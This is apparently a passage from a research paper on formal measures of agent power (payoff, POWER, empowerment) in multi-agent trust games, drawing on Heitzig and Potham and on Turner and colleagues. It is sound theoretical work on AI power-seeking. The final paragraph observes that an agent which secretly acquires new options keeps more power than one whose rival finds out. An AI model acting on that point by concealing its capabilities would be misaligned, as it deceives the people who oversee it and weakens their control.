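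The lemma about maxima is still true, but its premise fails here because adding an action at one point in a game can remove options at an earlier one. To the agent, the rival's policy is part of the transition rule. When the rival switches from trusting to refusing, the visit distribution that ends in sharing is no longer available from the start of the game, so F(s) is not a subset of F′(s). The inclusion requirement therefore does not apply there, as with the slippery floor. It does apply once the rival has trusted the agent, where the agent's best payoff rises from 2 to 3, which satisfies it.

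The loss also depends on what the rival believes. If the rival thinks the agent will share with probability p, trusting is worth 2p to the rival and refusing is worth 1, so it trusts whenever p is above 1/2. An agent that shares 60% of the time and grabs otherwise, with a rival that expects this, earns 2.4 on average, more than it did before it could grab.

An agent that could publicly give up the new action would get its 2 back. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper uses the same effect in the other direction, with a robot that limits its own actions to increase a person's power. The robot can do A or B, and the person has two buttons. They assume that a person who does not know how the robot will react expects the worst reaction not yet ruled out. If the buttons are unlabelled, both look equally useless, so the person presses one at random. Each goal then has a capability of 1/2, and individual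 power is −1 bit for ζ = 2. If the robot ignores the buttons and always does A, the person's power is 0 bits. If it commits itself to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person's power is 1 bit. The buttons may be wired identically in the first and last cases, so that an optimal agent would have the same options in both and only the modelled person's knowledge would differ.

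A response can also reduce a gain without reversing it. Heitzig and Potham's robot serves many people and combines their individual powers Iₕ into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ), with ξ > 0,

which favours equality. Suppose it divides a stock of resources between two people, each unit is worth 1 bit to whoever has it, and at first each person has half. One of them then gains an unrelated yes-or-no choice worth 1 bit. P is highest when both have the same power, so a robot that fully maximizes P moves half a unit to the other person. The first person ends up half a bit better off instead of a whole bit, and so does the second.

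### Empowerment and POWER with the rival held fixed

Measures of power for several agents usually avoid the problem by not letting the other agents respond. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a person's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the path of states, given a fixed policy for the robot. Averaging over the robot's actions under that policy leaves an ordinary single-agent environment, so the earlier proof for capacity applies unchanged. Heitzig and Potham let people adapt to the robot's visible past actions, but do not assume that people respond optimally to its policy, which nobody can observe directly.

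Turner and colleagues' paper does not settle how to define POWER for several agents. Their theorems concern a single agent, and they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. As with empowerment, the simplest extension fixes the rival's policy, finds the agent's best value against it for each reward function, and averages over reward functions. This respects inclusion as long as the rival's policy and the reward distribution do not change with the agent's option set. The alternative lets the rival choose its best response and averages the agent's resulting values.

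The two approaches can give changes in opposite directions. Suppose the agent in the trust game has two ways of sharing and gains three ways of grabbing. The payoff calculation keeps the numbers 2, 3 and 1. The POWER calculation gives the agent independent uniform rewards for the six possible end states and lets γ approach 1. The rival still gets 2 from sharing, 0 from grabbing and 1 from refusing. A rival that does not know the agent's goal expects it to share two times in five. The rival therefore refuses, because trusting is worth only 0.8 to it and refusing is worth 1.

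| Score at the start of the game | Before | After, rival still trusts | After, rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |

Every score rises if the rival's policy stays fixed but falls if the rival responds. If the rival could see the agent's goal, it would trust the agent only in the two fifths of cases where sharing is the agent's favourite outcome, and POWER would be about 0.633, still below the original 2/3.

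Partial distrust lowers POWER and empowerment less than full distrust does, if at all. Suppose the rival always trusted before the edit and trusts with probability q′ after it. POWER is then 1/2 + q′/3, which falls below 2/3 when q′ is less than 1/2. Empowerment is q′ log₂ 5, which falls below 1 bit when q′ is less than about 0.43.

Modelling the rival's response requires predicting what the agent will do, and empowerment does not include such a prediction. The zero in the last row of the table therefore depends on a model of the agent's behaviour that the modeller has to add. For payoff and POWER, the prediction comes from the agent's goals, but a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the score then depends on which one the modeller selects. Heitzig and Potham give this as one reason for fixing the model of human behaviour before the robot chooses its policy.

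A fixed rival is the right assumption when the rival cannot respond, for instance because it never learns that the agent has gained anything. An agent that secretly acquires the three ways of grabbing has a POWER of 5/6. If the rival finds out before moving, the agent's POWER is 1/2.
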